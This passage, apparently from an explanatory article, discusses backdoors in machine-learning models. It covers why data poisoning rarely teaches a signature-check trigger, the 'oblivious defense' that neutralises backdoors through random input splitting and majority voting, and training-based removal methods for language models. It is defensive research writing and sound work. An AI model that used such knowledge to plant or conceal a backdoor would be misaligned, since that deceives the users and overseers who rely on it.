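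A data poisoner could try to teach a model the signature check through examples, but the model would be very unlikely to learn it through ordinary training. Training improves a model in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss. A rule that is nearly a signature check does no better than guessing, so no series of small improvements leads to the full check. The model would more likely memorise the signatures in the examples or learn to respond to any long string of random characters, and a tester might be able to find either rule.

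The theorem therefore matters most to people who download a finished model or pay someone else to train one. The argument Khilar cites supports the opposite conclusion for poisoned data, but the misses by Microsoft's scanner and the failed searches in *ToxScreen* show that practical tools are still far from reliably reconstructing planted rules.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some tasks a defender can neutralise any backdoor without learning whether there is one.

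For example, suppose a task's correct answers follow the rule f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), where the inputs are strings of bits. The defender wants f(x) but suspects that x contains a trigger. The defender picks a random string r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input looks completely random on its own, so the attacker's trigger is very unlikely to appear in either.

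If the model is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, the procedure's result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with 11 different random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 3 in 100 million. This works however well the attacker hid the backdoor, because the defender never looks at the weights.

The protection works only when the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for another class with a simple mathematical description. Writing software has no known structure of this kind, so a developer cannot scramble a coding request into two random ones and combine the answers into a working program.

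For language models, the nearest practical equivalent is Huang and colleagues' method of planting a second backdoor and training it away. *Backdoor Collapse*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues, uses a similar approach and reports that known and unknown backdoors cluster in the same region of a model's internal activity. Unlike the oblivious defence, this approach comes with no proof that the unknown backdoor has been removed.
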